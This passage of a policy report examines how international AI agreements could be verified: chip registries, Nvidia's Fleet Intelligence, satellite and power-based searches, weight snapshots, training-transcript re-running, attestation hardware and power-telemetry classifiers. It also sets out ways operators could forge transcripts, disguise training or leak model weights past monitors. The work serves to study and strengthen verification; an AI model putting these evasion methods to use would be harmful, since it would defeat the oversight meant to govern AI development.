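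Foster has an interest in the bill's success, but other evidence supports his account. Independent technical experts told Reuters that the technology was readily available. Google's parent company, Alphabet, reportedly uses something similar to track its own AI chips across its data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a Heritage Foundation commentary supporting the bill, reports that developers have also demonstrated delay-based checks on H100s.

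The industry's description of such checks as "potentially infeasible" is partly fair, because nobody has tested them on millions of chips against smugglers trying to defeat them. But it is hard to reconcile with a bill that allows inspections and requires only feasible methods. Estimating which country a chip is in looks practical now, but securing the check against a government that can open the chip and extract its key is much harder.

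#### Where the bill stands

As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed the act. Its supporters have been trying to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In 2025, Representative Huizenga drafted it as an amendment to that year's bill. In July 2026, Beijing denounced a renewed attempt to include the act and two other chip measures (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

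Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled support for the chip bills on 3 December, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The sponsors needed only his approval to attach them to the defence bill. Faisal, citing Bloomberg, writes that House and Senate leaders had already agreed and might release the text within days. Both chambers would still have to pass it and the president sign it.

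Faisal describes the act as requiring location tracking or inventory monitoring. Feldgoise and his colleagues found inventory software, among other methods, insufficiently secure, so the act's effectiveness would depend heavily on the rules Commerce wrote afterwards.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already has software that could serve as a partial registry. In December 2025 it introduced Fleet Intelligence as an optional service for managing chips, and stated that the chips themselves contained no hardware tracking technology. Customers install a small program, called an agent, which sends readings from each machine to an Nvidia-hosted online portal. Nvidia's technical description of the 2026 release lists an inventory of chips across data centres and clouds, alerts about power use and temperature, and attestation, the chip's signed statement about its software.

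On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, younger companies that mainly rent out AI chips, to use the software. Nvidia describes the software as a tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. The software estimates location partly from communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

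Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 of Nvidia's data-centre chips, about 0.5% of all frontier AI chips by Koopmanschap and Barten's count. Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia did not say when the new requirement starts, which models it covers or what happens to customers that refuse. According to the same article, Nvidia says the attestation feature works only on its two newest generations of chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, which excludes the H100.

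Customers have to enrol their own machines, as Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* explains, and a smuggler would not enrol any. But Nvidia could compare enrolments with its sales. If a neocloud bought 10,000 chips and enrolled 8,000, Nvidia would know that 2,000 were unaccounted for. It hasn't announced that it will make this comparison or share the data with BIS outside audits. It says it will also continue to visit customers' sites.

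### Searching for undeclared sites

A registry can reveal that chips are missing, but finding them takes other evidence. How hard they are to find depends on the size of the hidden training run. The figures below assume H100s running for six months at 30% utilisation and drawing about 1.25 kilowatts each, in line with Sastry and colleagues' estimate for a cluster of 20,000.

| Training run | H100s needed | Power before cooling |
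|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU threshold | About 2,100 | 2.7 megawatts |
| 10²⁶ FLOP, the California threshold | About 21,000 | 27 megawatts |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the size of Grok 4's | About 107,000 | 133 megawatts |

**Satellite images** are most useful for the largest sites. A 133-megawatt data centre needs a substation, heavy power lines and rows of cooling equipment, and analysts can watch builders install them. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so infrared images can help show whether a building is in operation. A 2.7-megawatt cluster is harder to spot because it would fit inside an ordinary factory or a commercial data centre full of other servers. Heat from a neighbouring industrial plant could also mask the heat from a larger site.

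**Electricity records** can reveal a large customer with no obvious reason to use so much power. A government can demand these records from utilities at home, but for sites abroad it usually has to estimate consumption from the visible equipment. An operator with its own gas turbines would not appear in the grid's records, though the turbines and their fuel supply would be visible.

**Customs and company records** can help investigators trace chips to the data centres that house them. In *Covert Compute*, a report for the research organisation C4ADS, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate data to trace three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach China, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. Kondi also mapped the corporate ownership behind a $4.6 billion chip importer that was already under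 US scrutiny. This approach works only while the records remain available and smugglers leave a trail in them.

**Whistleblowers** may be the best source on small sites, which look unremarkable from outside. Construction workers, technicians and engineers all have to know something about the data centre they work on. But a state hiding one can limit what each of them knows and punish anyone who talks, so inspectors can't count on someone coming forward.

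#### Estimating the computing power of a foreign site

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows what outsiders can infer about a site in a rival country. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that the site, one of China's largest for AI, had only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI attributed the difference to chips, saying that China has plenty of energy but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia and its best ones are less energy-efficient.

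Any estimate of this kind is uncertain because the roof hides the chips. Power and cooling equipment indicate how much electricity a site can use, but its computing power also depends on which chips it contains. If Nvidia chips performed twice as many operations per watt as Huawei's, a hall that secretly contained Nvidia chips would have twice the computing power estimated by an analyst who assumed they were Huawei's. The estimate could also be twice the true figure if half the racks were still empty. An error of that size would not change the conclusion that Horinger is far smaller than Colossus 2, but it would matter for a treaty that limited each side to a fixed number of chips.

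Epoch AI also knew where to look for Horinger. An inspector searching for a secret data centre would have to pick it out from thousands of warehouses, factories and ordinary server halls. Koopmanschap and Barten find that this search fails first as the computation needed for a violation falls, which is consistent with the power figures in the table. A run the size of Grok 4's is hard to hide from satellites, but the clearest trace of a run just above the EU threshold might be a few thousand chips missing from a registry.

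## Checking that declared training runs are what was really run

A registry and location checks can show an inspector where an operator's chips are, but the operator still has to account for what the chips computed. Suppose a company declares that 50,000 chips spent six months answering chatbot queries and training a weather model. The same chip-hours could have trained a large language model in secret. Shavit's 2023 snapshot design would let an inspector tell the difference without seeing the company's models or data, and much later work on verification builds on it.

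### Evidence stored on the chip

A large model's weights do not fit in one chip's memory (those of Llama 3.1 405B would fill about ten H100s), so each chip in a training cluster stores part of the weights and updates it after every batch. A chip's memory therefore always contains a recent result of the training it is doing.

Shavit would have the chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls it, copy that part of the weights at random moments, because an operator who knew the timing could load harmless weights just before each copy. The firmware saves the copy, called a weight snapshot, in the operator's own storage. It also computes a hash of the snapshot, a short code that anyone can recompute from the same data but nobody can turn back into the data. It stores the hash on the chip, in memory that only the firmware can write to. The inspector learns nothing about the model from the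 hash, but the operator can't later substitute a different snapshot, because its hash wouldn't match the stored one.

To stop operators from switching the snapshots off, chips would have to run only firmware signed by the chipmaker, and chipmakers would sign only versions that take snapshots. Nvidia used a similar lock to limit cryptocurrency mining on some of its graphics cards.

A snapshot is millions of numbers that don't by themselves show what training produced them, so the operator also keeps a training transcript. It contains the run's settings, the training data in the order it was used, and checkpoints, which are complete copies of the weights saved at intervals. If repeating the training described in the transcript produces the numbers in the snapshot, the inspector has good evidence of what the chip was training. Shavit thinks it plausible that an operator could not construct a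 false transcript that produces the same numbers, but he leaves the proof to future work.

The inspector then picks chips at random from the registry and examines them at the data centre. If the operator doesn't want foreign visitors, it can ship the servers to a neutral site instead. For each chip, the inspector checks the serial number, reads the stored hashes and looks for signs of tampering. Shavit accepts that government hackers with physical access to a chip can defeat its security, but most ways of doing so leave physical damage. The operator then produces the transcript behind each hash, and the two sides test it on a computing cluster that both trust. If the transcript passes, they can use the same cluster to check whether the run followed the rule, for instance by adding up its computation or giving the finished model an agreed test. An operator that refuses to cooperate gives the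 inspector grounds for suspicion, as in a financial audit.

Shavit's design has an unsolved problem because AI chips also run climate models and other scientific work, and the firmware has no straightforward way to distinguish these jobs from neural network training. Some chips would need an exemption, and the guarantee would then cover only the chips that the operator lets the inspector monitor.

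### How many chips to inspect

A large training run uses many chips, and the inspector needs to find only one that holds an incriminating snapshot. Shavit's formula gives the number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period:

s ≥ [log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − q)] × (T_m ÷ T)

q = [H ÷ (a × T × C)] × (1 − e^(−f × T_m))

The symbols mean:

- s, the number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period
- p, the desired probability of catching the run
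- q, the chance that a single inspection finds evidence of it
- H, the size of the run in FLOP
- a, the number of operations one chip performs in a day
- T, the length of the run in days
- T_m, the length of a monitoring period in days
- C, the number of chips the operator owns
- f, the average number of snapshots each chip takes per day
- e, the mathematical constant, about 2.718

The first part of q is the share of the operator's chips that the run needs. The second is the probability that a chip has taken at least one snapshot during the monitoring period. The rest of the formula gives the number of draws needed to reduce the chance of missing every chip with evidence of the run to 1 − p.

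Shavit's example assumes H100s that run at 10¹⁵ operations per second and save a snapshot every ten days on average. A run of 2.56 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the size of Google's 2022 PaLM model, would need about 81 of these chips for 365 days, or 8.1% of a stock of 1,000. By the end of a 30-day monitoring period, 95% of the 81 chips will hold a snapshot from the run, so each chip inspected has a 7.7% chance of revealing it. To have a 90% chance of detecting the run, the inspector must check 29 chips over the year, or between two and three a month.

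The first row of the table below comes from Shavit, and the second applies his formula to a run the size of Grok 4's.

| Training run | H100s needed to finish in a year | Inspections a year if the operator has 1,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM, 2.56 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 82 | 29 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Grok 4, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 15,900 | Too few chips for the run | 14 | 1,530 |

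For a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, an operator with a million H100s would face about 152 inspections a year, or about three a week, which is a small burden for a company with that many chips.

The figure of 152 inspections depends on two assumptions, one that makes it too high and one that makes it too low. Shavit assumes the chips run at full speed. At the more realistic 30%, the run would occupy over three times as many chips, and 45 inspections would be enough. But snapshots from the first H operations can't prove a violation, because the operator could have stopped at the limit. The formula therefore covers only runs of at least 2 × H. To catch a run that totals 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the inspector has to set H at half that, which roughly doubles the number of inspections from 152 to 305.

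An operator can do little to avoid detection by changing the training schedule. If it uses fewer chips for longer, each inspection is less likely to include a chip used in the run, but more inspections take place before the run ends. Shavit finds that this lowers the probability of detection by less than 5%. Spreading the work over more chips makes detection more likely.

Taking the snapshots could be more disruptive. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, some chip would take a snapshot about every nine seconds. Chips in training wait for each other, so if each snapshot held up the whole cluster for a second, it would be idle more than a tenth of the time. Taking snapshots a tenth as often would solve that, but by the formula it would raise the number of inspections from 152 to about 560.

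#### Inspectors for the whole world

Shavit also estimated the staff needed to catch any run of about 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere in the world, within 30 days of its end and with 90% probability. He assumed ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and treated them as a single stock because a government might make several companies contribute chips to one secret run. This would require about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, the job would take 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. That rate would be easier to reach if operators brought the chips to a central place.

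There are already more chips than Shavit assumed. Koopmanschap and Barten count 20.2 million frontier chips. With that many chips, running at the speed Shavit assumed, the same task would take about 470 inspectors, or fewer than 50 for runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, and both are modest numbers for an international agency.

The estimate covers only the physical inspections. An inspector can't tell from part of a model's weights how large the whole run was, so the operator must supply a transcript for every sampled chip, even one that was running a student's small experiment. With about three snapshots per chip, 232,000 inspections would produce roughly 700,000 snapshots a year to match with transcripts. Whether the scheme is practical therefore depends on how much work it takes to test a transcript and how reliable the test is.

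### Re-running part of the training

In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) developed the basic test for a different purpose. They wanted to let a company prove that it had trained a model, for example in a dispute with someone who had stolen a copy. The company saves checkpoints during training and records which data went into each batch. A checker later picks some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, repeats the recorded steps from the earlier one and sees whether the result is close to the later one. A thief who has only the final weights would need to invent a believable path to them from a random start. Jia and colleagues concluded that working backwards along such a path takes at least as much computation as training the model.

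Re-running a random sample of a training run can be enough to check it, and takes less computation than repeating the whole run. If a transcript has 1,000 segments and 10% of them are false, re-running 22 segments gives a 90% chance of including at least one false one. For a frontier model, even this sample takes a lot of computation. For Grok 4, 2.2% of the computation is 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk and would take a cluster of 1,000 H100s 14 months. Saving ten times as many checkpoints would shorten each segment and cut the time to about six weeks, but each checkpoint may take up terabytes.

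Companies that train models for paying customers could use the same test. In *OVIG* (2026), a model's owner publishes a training task, a provider carries it out and commits to a record of every stage, and a committee re-runs randomly chosen intervals. The provider is paid only if all the re-run intervals pass. Checking is easier here than in arms inspection because the task is public and the provider has no second, secret model to hide.

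An operator under inspection has more means of forgery than a thief because it knows the true transcript and can alter it. It may also be willing to spend more on a forgery than the run itself cost. Other researchers soon found ways to fool the original test. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed both resistance to such attacks and scaling to the largest models as unsolved.

### Forged transcripts

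Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, address the harder problem of verifying training data when the operator may lie about it. They call this goal "proof-of-training-data". Their tests take little enough computation to apply to every segment of a training run, so only suspicious segments need to be re-run.

One defence in Choi and colleagues' scheme prevents the operator from choosing the starting weights and the order of the data. An operator free to choose them might start close to the weights it wanted to end with, or arrange harmless data to push the model in a chosen direction. The scheme requires the operator to derive both from a hash of the entire dataset. Changing one character in one document then produces a completely different order, so the operator can't adjust the data to fit a result it already has.

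Another test uses an effect in neural networks that the three researchers believe nobody had documented before. For a short time after training on a passage, a model predicts it slightly better than comparable text it has never seen. If, according to a transcript, the model trained on certain documents just before checkpoint 9, the improvement on those documents should peak at checkpoint 9. An inspector can look for the peak by running a small sample of the data through a few checkpoints. With a 1% sample, the new tests take 1.3% as much computation as the original training.

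Choi and colleagues tried several forgeries on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters:

- When they joined the beginning of one run to the end of another, the weights jumped at the join, and the later checkpoints showed no memory of the earlier data.
- When they smoothed the jump by inventing checkpoints in between, the invented ones showed no memory of the data they had supposedly just read.
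- When they left out data that the transcript claimed, the test of memory detected even small omissions.
- When they trained on extra, undeclared data, the memory test failed, because an inspector can't test for documents nobody has mentioned. Re-running the segment did reveal the additions, even when they amounted to only 5% of computer code mixed into ordinary web text.

The last forgery, training on extra data, matters most for a rule against dangerous training data. If the operator spreads the extra data through much of the run, re-running a few random segments will probably expose it. If the operator puts a lot of it into a few segments, the weights change by a suspicious amount. But Choi and colleagues concede that both checks would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments. The checks would also miss small changes made directly to the weights, which could plant a hidden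 behaviour.

Two other limits have become more serious since 2023. First, training GPT-2 took about 6.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and training Grok 4 took some 75 million times as much. The memory effect grew stronger with model size up to a billion parameters, which is encouraging, but frontier models are hundreds of times larger. Second, the method does not apply to reinforcement learning, which is now a larger part of training, because the model produces its own training data during the run and the operator can't commit to the data beforehand.

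Inspectors do have one advantage, which is that an operator must commit to its transcript before it knows which tests they will use. Shavit suggests that inspectors keep some tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with some of its methods. That would deter an operator that fears being caught, but it would not prove that the transcript is accurate.

### Getting the same answer twice

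Re-running declared training is a clear test only if honest training repeats exactly, and until recently it didn't. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. AI chips add many numbers in parallel, and the order can change from one run to the next. Over thousands of steps, the weights from two honest runs of the same training drift apart.

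Choi and colleagues therefore measure the mismatch as a fraction of how far the weights moved during the segment:

error = |W′ − W₁| ÷ [½ × (|W′ − W₀| + |W₁ − W₀|)]

W₀ is the checkpoint at the start of the segment, W₁ is the one the operator reported at the end, and W′ is what the inspector gets by re-running it. The bars stand for the distance between two sets of weights. The inspector accepts the segment if the error is below a chosen limit. A limit that is too strict would reject honest operators whose chips rounded differently, and one that is too loose could accept forged checkpoints.

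This problem has shrunk a good deal in 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report by the Chinese developer DeepSeek on its model, describes software that makes training and inference repeat bit for bit "with minimal performance overhead". DeepSeek wanted this for its own debugging, because a failure is easier to trace if it happens the same way each time. With such software, the inspector could set the limit at zero, and any undeclared data in a re-run segment would show.

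Exact repetition also helps with reinforcement learning, where the inspector would have to regenerate the model's attempts at each problem. The obstacle was that a chip may calculate differently depending on how many requests it is handling together. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes how Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, fixed this in 2025 and got identical answers from an eight-billion-parameter model 1,000 times in a row, with a slowdown of about 61.5%. *Detent* (2026) found that the deterministic modes of two widely used programs took 1.6 to 10 times as long per token as the normal mode, and presents a method that runs at close to normal speed.

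With tools like these, an operator could commit in advance to the problems, random seeds and software, and an inspector could reproduce the model's attempts from a checkpoint. This would work for a model solving mathematics problems, but for an AI agent that learned by browsing live websites, the operator would also need to record everything the websites sent back.

*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* calls exact repetition of a training run "a tractable engineering problem", and the evidence supports that. But the inspector needs the same type of chip, the same software and the same arrangement of the work. A forger can also exploit the segments that nobody re-runs.

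### A data centre that both sides trust

Companies are unlikely to hand their training transcripts to a rival government. Shavit proposes checking them on a neutral cluster with no connection to the outside world. The inspector supplies the hashes, the operator supplies the data, and the cluster checks that they match. It then re-runs the chosen training segments and reports only whether the operator passed or failed. The cluster must not keep a copy of the data afterwards.

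*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) shows how such checks could support the claim that no forbidden run took place. The operator accounts for its chip-hours, the inspector re-runs a sample of the declared work, and both sides check whether the remaining chip-hours would be enough for a violation. For example, 100,000 H100s at 30% utilisation can perform about 4.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in six months. If the verified work accounts for 98% of that, the remainder is below 10²⁵ FLOP. But this calculation depends on an accurate utilisation figure. An operator that declared 30% and secretly achieved 33% would have another 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP to use. Baker and colleagues list estimating a workload's best achievable utilisation among the open research problems.

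Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing "a tall order". Each side has to believe that the other has not planted anything in the cluster's chips, and the hardware has to match whatever the operator used. Zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the data behind it, could in principle make the cluster unnecessary, but Shavit judged them far too slow for long sequences of training steps on models with billions of parameters. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) uses such a proof for the narrower task of certifying how a model checkpoint performs on an evaluation that the auditor chooses after the developer has committed to the checkpoint. This could show that a model falls below an agreed level of ability, but not how much computation or which data produced it.

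*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes a device that reduces the hardware both sides must trust. It sits on the cables between a data centre and the outside world and hashes everything that passes. The inspector receives only the hashes. Optical splitters, simple components that divide a beam of light, give each side its own view of what the other's equipment sends, so neither has to trust a processor that the other might have altered. The inspector later picks some hashes, and the operator must reproduce the traffic behind them in a secure facility. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random challenges have a 96% chance of finding at least one.

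The device would make it hard to get a secretly trained model out of the building, though it would not stop the training itself. Its main weakness is again that re-runs don't exactly repeat the original. If the check tolerates small differences in a chatbot's answers, an operator can hide data in them. By the paper's worst-case estimate, a fully used cluster of 200,000 chips could leak a one-terabyte model this way in under three days. The deterministic software described above would prevent most of this leakage. Nobody has built the device yet, but the paper predicts that a demonstration would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

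### Attestation and guarantee processors

All these methods reconstruct what a chip did from the evidence it left. With attestation, the chip itself would produce a statement about the software it is running, signed with a key built into the chip at the factory. If that software counts operations or blocks training beyond a limit, an inspector who trusts the signature doesn't need to rerun any of the training.

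Attestation's main limitation has been its poor coverage of work spread across many chips. In April 2025, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues reported in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that the protected mode on Nvidia's chips did not yet support work shared among several of them, and that Nvidia had suggested the next generation would. A year later Ansari, relying on their account, still considered attestation suitable for tasks on a single chip but not for a frontier training run. Newer chips may do better, but support for one server or one rack would still fall far short of covering a cluster of 100,000 chips.

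The other difficulty is security, because chipmakers designed these features to protect cloud customers from snooping by others on the same hardware. Under a treaty, they would have to withstand a government that owns the chip and can take it apart. Ansari notes that researchers have repeatedly broken Intel's protected mode for ordinary processors. He rates attestation against such an opponent as still needing research and development, which on his scale means that it is technically plausible but has no working prototype.

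Petrie and colleagues propose a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, designed from the start to withstand that opponent. It puts the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, which monitors all the data and instructions that go in or out. Guarantee processors in different enclosures can exchange signed messages and combine their counts, so the operator of a whole cluster could prove that training a model took fewer than an agreed number of operations without revealing the exact figure. If someone tries to open the enclosure, it erases the secret keys, and it could also destroy the chip by blowing tiny fuses. The design would be open source so that every government could examine it.

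The same device could also enforce rules. Its owner, or a group of states, could program it to block training above a limit, or to disable the chip unless it installed an update every three months. Enforcement would be powerful against smugglers and terrorists, who don't care about being caught. But states might well object to chips that foreigners can switch off, and Petrie and colleagues make enforcement optional.

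They are "confident that some variant of this proposal is technically feasible", but expect early versions to compromise on security and on the complexity of the rules. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Ansari cites a slower estimate for mechanisms built into new chips, which would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. He found no functional prototype of on-chip metering in the literature he surveyed up to April 2026.

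### Groups of chips with slow outside connections

A cruder approach is to make large training runs physically impractical. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of, say, 128 chips with fast links inside the group and very slow ones to the outside. A chatbot's short answers would fit through the slow link, but the updates that chips exchange in training would not. The inspector only has to check the cabling and never sees any code. A group of 128 H100s working alone would need about eight years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP.

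How well this works depends on the speed of the outside link. Ansari mentions a proposal for a limit of one gigabyte per second. At that speed, sending an update to all the weights of Llama 3.1 405B takes 13 and a half minutes, so sending the million or so updates of an ordinary training run would take some 26 years. The methods that cut communication 500-fold would reduce that to 19 days, so the limit would have to be much lower.

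The limit could be set at about one megabyte per second for a group of 128 chips, which is all they need if each chip produces 2,000 tokens a second and each token takes up four bytes. At that limit, Llama's updates would take about 50 years even with the 500-fold saving. But the limit would leave little room for customers who send images or video, and some operators would ask for more. It would also do little to restrict the part of reinforcement learning in which a model generates attempts, since those are text too.

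Ansari rates limits that use external network equipment as near-term and limits built into the chips as speculative. Both judgements seem fair. External limits are the most practical hardware method for chips that an operator has promised to use only for inference, but they can't help with chips that are supposed to be training.

### Combining the methods between rival states

Each of these methods has a known way to fail, so treaty proposals combine several. Baker and colleagues draw on the literature and 18 expert interviews to describe six layers of verification. Each layer is meant to verify compliance by itself once fully developed.

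| Layer | How it would expose a false declaration | Main weakness | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chip logs or signs a record of its work | A state may tamper with the chip or distrust its maker | In commercial use, but not secure enough for a treaty |
| Network taps | Traffic between chips doesn't match the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Designs only |
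| Sensors, such as power meters, with re-running | Declared work fails a re-run or doesn't add up to the total | Forged data and code; needs a trusted cluster | Exact re-running now practical; the rest still research |
| Whistleblower programmes | An employee reports the violation | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are | Available now |
| Interviews of staff | Accounts contradict each other | People may lie successfully | Available now |
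| National intelligence | Spies or intercepted messages reveal it | Hard for other countries to verify | In use |

The scheme is appealing because combining layers makes a violation much less likely to go undetected. If three layers each miss a violation 30% of the time, and for unrelated reasons, all three will miss it less than 3% of the time. Baker and colleagues describe the layers as "largely independent", which is true of a network tap and a whistleblower, for example, but less true of the technical layers. Data from taps and sensors are analysed in a trusted cluster, so a state that had corrupted the cluster could defeat both. Interviews and whistleblower programmes also both fail if a government can frighten its engineers into silence.

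Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical obstacle they identified, but warned that states could probably get around the chip features, taps and sensors until researchers made substantial progress. A year earlier, Scher and Thiergart found that the vast majority of the approaches they studied needed years of work. Work in 2026 removed one obstacle, inexact repetition, and produced a buildable design for another part of the system, but it did not produce tamper-proof chips or a trusted cluster.

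Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can make up for some of the missing technology. Inspectors who live at a data centre and can watch the cables rely less on mechanisms built into the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a draft international agreement, published in 2025 by Scher and other colleagues, under which states would move their AI chips into monitored facilities. It is the only one of the eight proposals they compare that includes this. Inspectors would have continuing access to the chips, and the agreement would combine cameras, measurements outside the chips, on-chip mechanisms and the re-running of declared work. Large training runs would need approval beforehand. If these checks could not establish what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off, and inspectors would verify that they stayed off.

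That last rule means the agreement could take effect before the technology is ready. Koopmanschap and Barten expect such a regime to be technically sufficient, because an inspector left in doubt can always have the power shut off. Their analysis leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty objections, which would probably decide whether any government signed. A country that had broken no rule could lose the use of its chips because a test was inconclusive. Better methods of re-running and attestation would make this less frequent, and Koopmanschap and Barten think that would make states more willing to join.

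## Telling training from other work by its power use and telemetry

Workload classification uses readings such as power draw and temperature to tell training from inference and other computing. This is much easier than establishing exactly what a chip computed. An inspector can do that by re-running a segment of training, but needs the operator's data and a cluster that both sides trust. Classification would be enough to check a promise that a data centre does only inference. Cloud providers would also need it to recognise the parts of a split training run.

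In April 2026 Ansari rated workload classification as ready for use with cooperative operators, citing an earlier classifier that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy. But nobody had yet tested it systematically against operators that disguise their training, and Ansari found no published false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use. Several studies have since provided such tests and false-alarm rates.

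### Why training leaves a trace

Each training step consists of a forward pass, a backward pass and an optimiser update, which changes the weights. Inference needs only the forward pass. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a token uses roughly three times as much energy as processing it in inference. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) treats this as the basic constraint on anyone hiding training, who can shift the energy use around but can't avoid it while still updating the weights.

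The threefold difference doesn't show directly on a power meter, because the inspector doesn't know how many tokens the chip has processed. A chip can use about the same energy to train on a million tokens or to run inference on three million. Rahman and Tajdari also tried 286 configurations of non-training work on an H100. In 101 of them, the ratio of computation to memory traffic was within the range typical of training. One of the closest matches was prefill, the stage of inference in which a model processes the user's prompt before generating an answer.

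The pattern over time is more distinctive. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that the optimiser update distinguishes training most clearly. They expect the chip's memory speed to limit this part of the training step, leaving the processor cores partly idle. The current drops briefly during each update, and ordinary inference produces no dip quite like it.

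The power use of a large training run rises and falls in a regular cycle because its chips work in step. They draw close to full power while computing, then much less while they exchange results. *Switching-Reference Voltage Control for Distribution Systems with AI-Training Data Centers* (2026) reports that the resulting swings in a data centre's demand can reach hundreds of megawatts within seconds. Measurements on large H100 clusters, cited in *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026), show swings that repeat at intervals from one second to tens of seconds. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) describes a year of grid measurements by the American utility Dominion, in which one such cycle, of about 2.5 seconds, at first looked like a stability problem.

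### Chip telemetry and outside sensors

An inspector can get these readings from the chip itself or from a separate sensor. Nvidia's chips already measure their own power draw, temperature and activity, and software can collect the figures once a second without noticeably slowing the work. More detailed profiling tools slow the work too much for continuous monitoring. Rahman and Tajdari cite an overhead of 1,200% to 5,300% for an earlier method that used Nvidia's profiler, so an hour's work would take 13 to 54 hours.

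Whether the inspector can trust the chip's own readings depends on who controls the machine. A cloud customer controls only its own programs, so the cloud provider can collect telemetry that the customer can't alter. An operator that owns the hardware can also control the host computer. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) warn in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that anyone with full control of the host can reset, forge or suppress the counters, even on high-end chips such as the H100. A better classifier wouldn't help if the readings were false, so an inspector would need secure hardware that protects the readings, signs them and confirms that nobody has replaced the monitoring software.

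Monfared and colleagues looked for an alternative to trusted counters. The inspector sends the chip computing puzzles at random times and measures how quickly it answers. Late answers suggest the chip is busy with something else. Monfared and colleagues present the results as indications of how heavily a chip is in use, not as proof. The puzzles also take up capacity and power that the operator could otherwise use for its own work.

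A sensor outside the chip avoids forged counters because the inspector owns it and its readings don't pass through the operator's software. It could be a clamp around a server's power cable or a meter on the supply to a whole building. The inspector needs physical access to install it and must then stop anyone from tampering with it. Gargiulo and Kulp say this would probably require a continuous presence at the site. A clamp measures only current, while the chip reports several quantities. However, the clamp can take millions of readings a second, and readings that detailed may reveal something about the model as well as the type of work.

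### Accuracy on ordinary and disguised work

Rahman and Tajdari tested telemetry on nine Nvidia chip models, from a laptop graphics card to the B200. They recorded nine signals once a second, covering power draw, temperature, clock speeds, memory use, how busy the chip was and the data moving in and out. They made 1,404 runs, of which 867 were training, 352 inference and 185 other work such as scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. They fitted a random forest, a standard statistical method that combines the predictions of many decision trees.

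Using half a minute of readings at a time, the classifier was 98.2% accurate on runs it had not been fitted to. It recognised 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other work. This is a good result, since almost half of the training runs were disguised. The classifier was also at least 99.4% accurate when Rahman and Tajdari left one chip model out of the data and tested it on that model, perhaps because many of the same programs had run on the other eight models.

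Gargiulo and Kulp used an outside sensor, a current probe around the power cable of a single H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work, at about ten million readings a second. The recordings covered 25 non-AI programs and 17 open-weight language models with between 4 billion and 21 billion parameters, each recorded during inference and three kinds of training. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for language models absent from its training data. Accuracy fell only to about 95% when they used one reading in every 256, so a working system may not need laboratory equipment.

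Both studies then tried to defeat their own classifiers. In each of five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari invented new disguises and then refitted the classifier, ending up with 20 families of disguise. To estimate how well the classifier would detect a new one, they fitted it to all the families but one and tested it on the one left out. Detection averaged 95.2% for disguises that didn't depend on inside knowledge of the classifier, and was 87% and 43% for the two families that did. Once the classifier had examples of a disguise, it detected that disguise every time. An inspector facing a hostile state would have no such examples, so the lower figures are the better guide to that case.

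Gargiulo and Kulp made 680 recordings of training under four disguises. Their classifier detected at least 99% of the training under three of them, even though it had no examples of the disguise being tested. Under the fourth, it detected between 48% and 88%, depending on the language model. Adding a test for individual optimiser updates raised this to at least 98%, but also caused some extra false alarms on recordings they had held back.

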